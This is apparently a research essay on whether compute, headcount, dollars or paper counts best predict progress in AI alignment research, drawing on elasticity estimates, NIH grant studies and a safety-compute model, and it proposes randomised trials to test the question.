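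In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to directly estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at AI companies. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could cause runaway progress without more chips. If labour and compute are complements, even unlimited AI researchers would soon have to wait for experiments to finish.

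Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The main estimates use 27 company-years, although the periods the paper lists for each company add up to 25. The method relies on how companies respond to prices. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, and *σ* says how much more:

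ln(compute ÷ researchers) = *σ* × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a company with *σ* = 1 will double its compute per researcher. With *σ* = 2.58, it will use six times as much per researcher, and with *σ* near 0, it will use almost the same amount as before.

Over the decade, the price of a computing operation fell sharply relative to wages, and compute per employee grew even faster. The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution is therefore 2.58, which means compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

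The alternative estimate measures compute in experiments rather than operations. Companies may need to test ideas on models close in size to their newest ones, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided each company's research compute by the compute it used for training, which gives the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Experiments became more expensive because models grew faster than the price of an operation fell. Their price rose faster than wages, but companies didn't replace experiments with people. The estimate is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that companies need experiments and researchers in fixed proportions.

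Suppose a company's research compute and the size of its newest model both grow a hundredfold while its staff stays the same. Each researcher then has a hundred times as much compute if it is measured in operations, but the same amount if it is measured in experiments at the newest model's scale. So the disagreement between the two estimates is about which unit is right.

The data can't settle the question. No company publishes its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they concede that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources.

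The baseline result is also less stable than they suggest. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the baseline estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. In the other checks, it ranged from 1.49 to 2.77. The estimates based on experiments stayed between −0.77 and 0.13, but all of these estimates rely on the same assumed ratio.

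More recent economic models leave the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, provided that it and model capabilities are strong complements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines how AI labour might replace human labour and leaves bottlenecks in experimental compute to future research.

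The answer may well differ between alignment agendas. Someone who studies small open models can keep using them after companies train larger ones, so their experiments needn't get more expensive, but someone who tests whether monitoring works on the newest models needs more compute with each generation. Dollars are probably a better guide to the first agenda than to the second, but nobody has estimated *σ* for either.

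### More effort for the same progress

Even a perfect measure of effort predicts little without some idea of how quickly returns diminish. Bloom and colleagues, who measure effort by dividing research spending by a skilled worker's wage, found that effort has risen substantially across many industries, products and companies while each researcher's productivity has fallen sharply. Doubling chip density at the usual rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

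This fits the logarithmic curve fairly well. If total effort doubles every ten years, the curve predicts the same amount of progress every decade, and the chip industry achieved steady doublings with ever more researchers. Other curves could fit too, and nobody knows whether alignment research behaves like chip design.

The result also depends on how we measure progress. Suppose one generation of engineers doubles the number of transistors on a chip from 1 million to 2 million, and a later generation with 18 times as many people doubles it from 1 billion to 2 billion. Each later engineer is an eighteenth as productive if we count doublings, but about 56 times as productive if we count transistors added. Economists have good reason to count doublings, since they measure economic growth as a percentage. Alignment researchers haven't agreed on a measure of progress, so we can't say whether their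 productivity is rising or falling.

Studies of grants come closer to what a funder wants to know. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scores applications and funds most of them in order of score. Applicants just above and below the cut-off are likely to be similar, so comparing them shows the effect of the funding. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011) used this method on all applications for standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over the next five years, a 7% increase.

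If one extra paper is a 7% increase, comparable applicants would publish about 14 papers without the grant and 15 with it. The extra paper therefore cost the full $1.7 million, 15 times the average of about $110,000 found by dividing the grant by all 15 papers. Discussions of AI safety funding often use averages like this, which can understate the cost of an extra paper by just as much.

The likely explanation is that many rejected applicants found money elsewhere. If a typical rejected applicant raised $1.2 million from other sources, the grant added only $500,000 to a scientist's funding, and the extra paper cost $500,000. The same could happen to an alignment funder whose favourite applicants also appeal to other funders. Counting only the applicant's own papers also misses much of the effect, because trainees and staff paid by a grant publish some papers without the grant holder.

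*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* looks at whole research areas instead of individual applicants, using quirks in the NIH's rules that gave some areas more money than others. It links grants to the papers they supported, and those papers to the company patents that cite them. An extra $10 million led to 2.3 more patents. So dollars predict output in medical research, but neither study tests whether they predict it better than headcount or equipment.

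### Assumed returns to safety research

Models of AI safety need a number for the returns to safety research, and since nobody has measured it, they assume one. Gan makes compute the only measured input. Safety knowledge accumulates at a rate that depends on the share of a company's compute that goes to safety research, compared with a reference share of 5%:

rate of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

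Half of the learning at the reference share needs no dedicated compute and might come, for example, from studying models that customers already use. The other half grows with the square root of dedicated compute, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about 21%. In one of Gan's scenarios, raising the share to 14.8% by taking compute from customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

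The model doesn't include researchers, so under its assumptions a company that hired 100 more safety researchers without giving them more chips would learn nothing extra, and one that tripled its safety compute without hiring anyone would get the full benefit. This may be reasonable if AI agents do most of the research, as they might in the period Gan describes. For agendas that depend on people today, the model probably exaggerates what chips alone can do.

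The value of an extra chip also depends heavily on the assumption that half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. If three quarters needed none, doubling the safety share would speed up learning by only 10%, and if nine tenths needed none, by only 4%. Gan tests both values to see whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. At a half or three quarters, the answer depends on how much of the compute that capability research eventually frees could serve customers. At nine tenths, capability research is the better source regardless of how much of that compute customers could use.

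The model's value for the overall productivity of safety research is also a judgement. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the risk of losing control of AI at 75% if development continues at full speed and at 40% under a stricter regime. Gan interprets the stricter regime as a 12-month pause at the start and chooses the productivity that produces the 40%. Gan writes that the numbers are implications of the example's judgements, not estimates. The model can show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but it is not evidence that compute predicts safety progress better than headcount does.

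Another approach, suggested in an online discussion of AI safety careers, assumes that each doubling of cumulative quality-adjusted effort cuts the risk of an AI disaster by 5 to 10%. McAleese's figures of 600 technical staff and 21% annual growth imply roughly 3,000 researcher-years of work so far. One more researcher-year would then cut the remaining risk by between 1 part in 40,000 and 1 part in 20,000.

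No measurement supports the assumption that each doubling of cumulative effort cuts the risk by 5 to 10%, and the range means little without a unit of effort. McAleese's estimate of technical staff doubled between 2022 and 2025. If growth was steady, cumulative effort also doubled, which implies that three years of work cut the risk by 5 to 10%. Over the same years, the cumulative number of safety papers published since 2019 at the three big machine learning conferences rose from 114 to 1,329, or about 3.5 doublings. With papers as the unit, the assumption implies a cut of 17 to 31%.

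Critics of this approach have also questioned the shape of the curve. Under the rule, a hundredfold increase in effort produces a cut of 29 to 50%. But one brilliant researcher might have almost no chance of solving alignment alone, while a well-run organisation with 100 times the talent might have a good chance. Returns would then increase over part of the range, and an agenda with very little effort behind it could be a worse choice than one about to reach a useful size.

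### No test on alignment research so far

None of these studies measured alignment research. Nobody seems to have tested whether headcount, dollars, compute or papers best predicts progress on an alignment agenda, so a funder who uses any of them to predict returns is relying on analogy with other kinds of research.

A test would need a measure of progress separate from the units being compared. Paper counts are unsuitable because an agenda that publishes more per person would appear to have higher returns. Gan would need to know how much particular safety work reduces the assessed risk, which no company reports. A panel could instead list an agenda's open problems in advance and later judge which ones researchers had solved.

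The funder would also have to assign support by lottery, since promising teams tend to attract both people and chips. It could offer half of the participating teams money for a researcher and the other half chips of the same value. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to estimate the elasticity in AI research generally, and alignment teams could join similar trials.

The field's small size is a serious obstacle. Baruffaldi and Gaessler used 244 pairs of scientists to detect a 16% change in output. Arb Research lists about 70 alignment agendas, which would make at most 35 pairs. If progress on these agendas varied as much as the scientists' output, an effect would have to be about 42%, or 2.6 times as large, to be detected as clearly. A trial with individual researchers could have more participants, but it would miss any effect the participants had on their colleagues.

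Automated researchers could provide a cheaper first test on problems where results can be scored. Suppose Anthropic had teams of 2, 5 or 12 agents work on each of its ten alignment failures, and tested each team size with half, normal and double the usual number of chips. At $4 per agent-hour and 48 hours per run, the agents for these 90 runs would cost about $110,000, not including chips for training. The scores would show how well extra agents make up for missing chips, which would be the first estimate of *σ* for any kind of alignment research.
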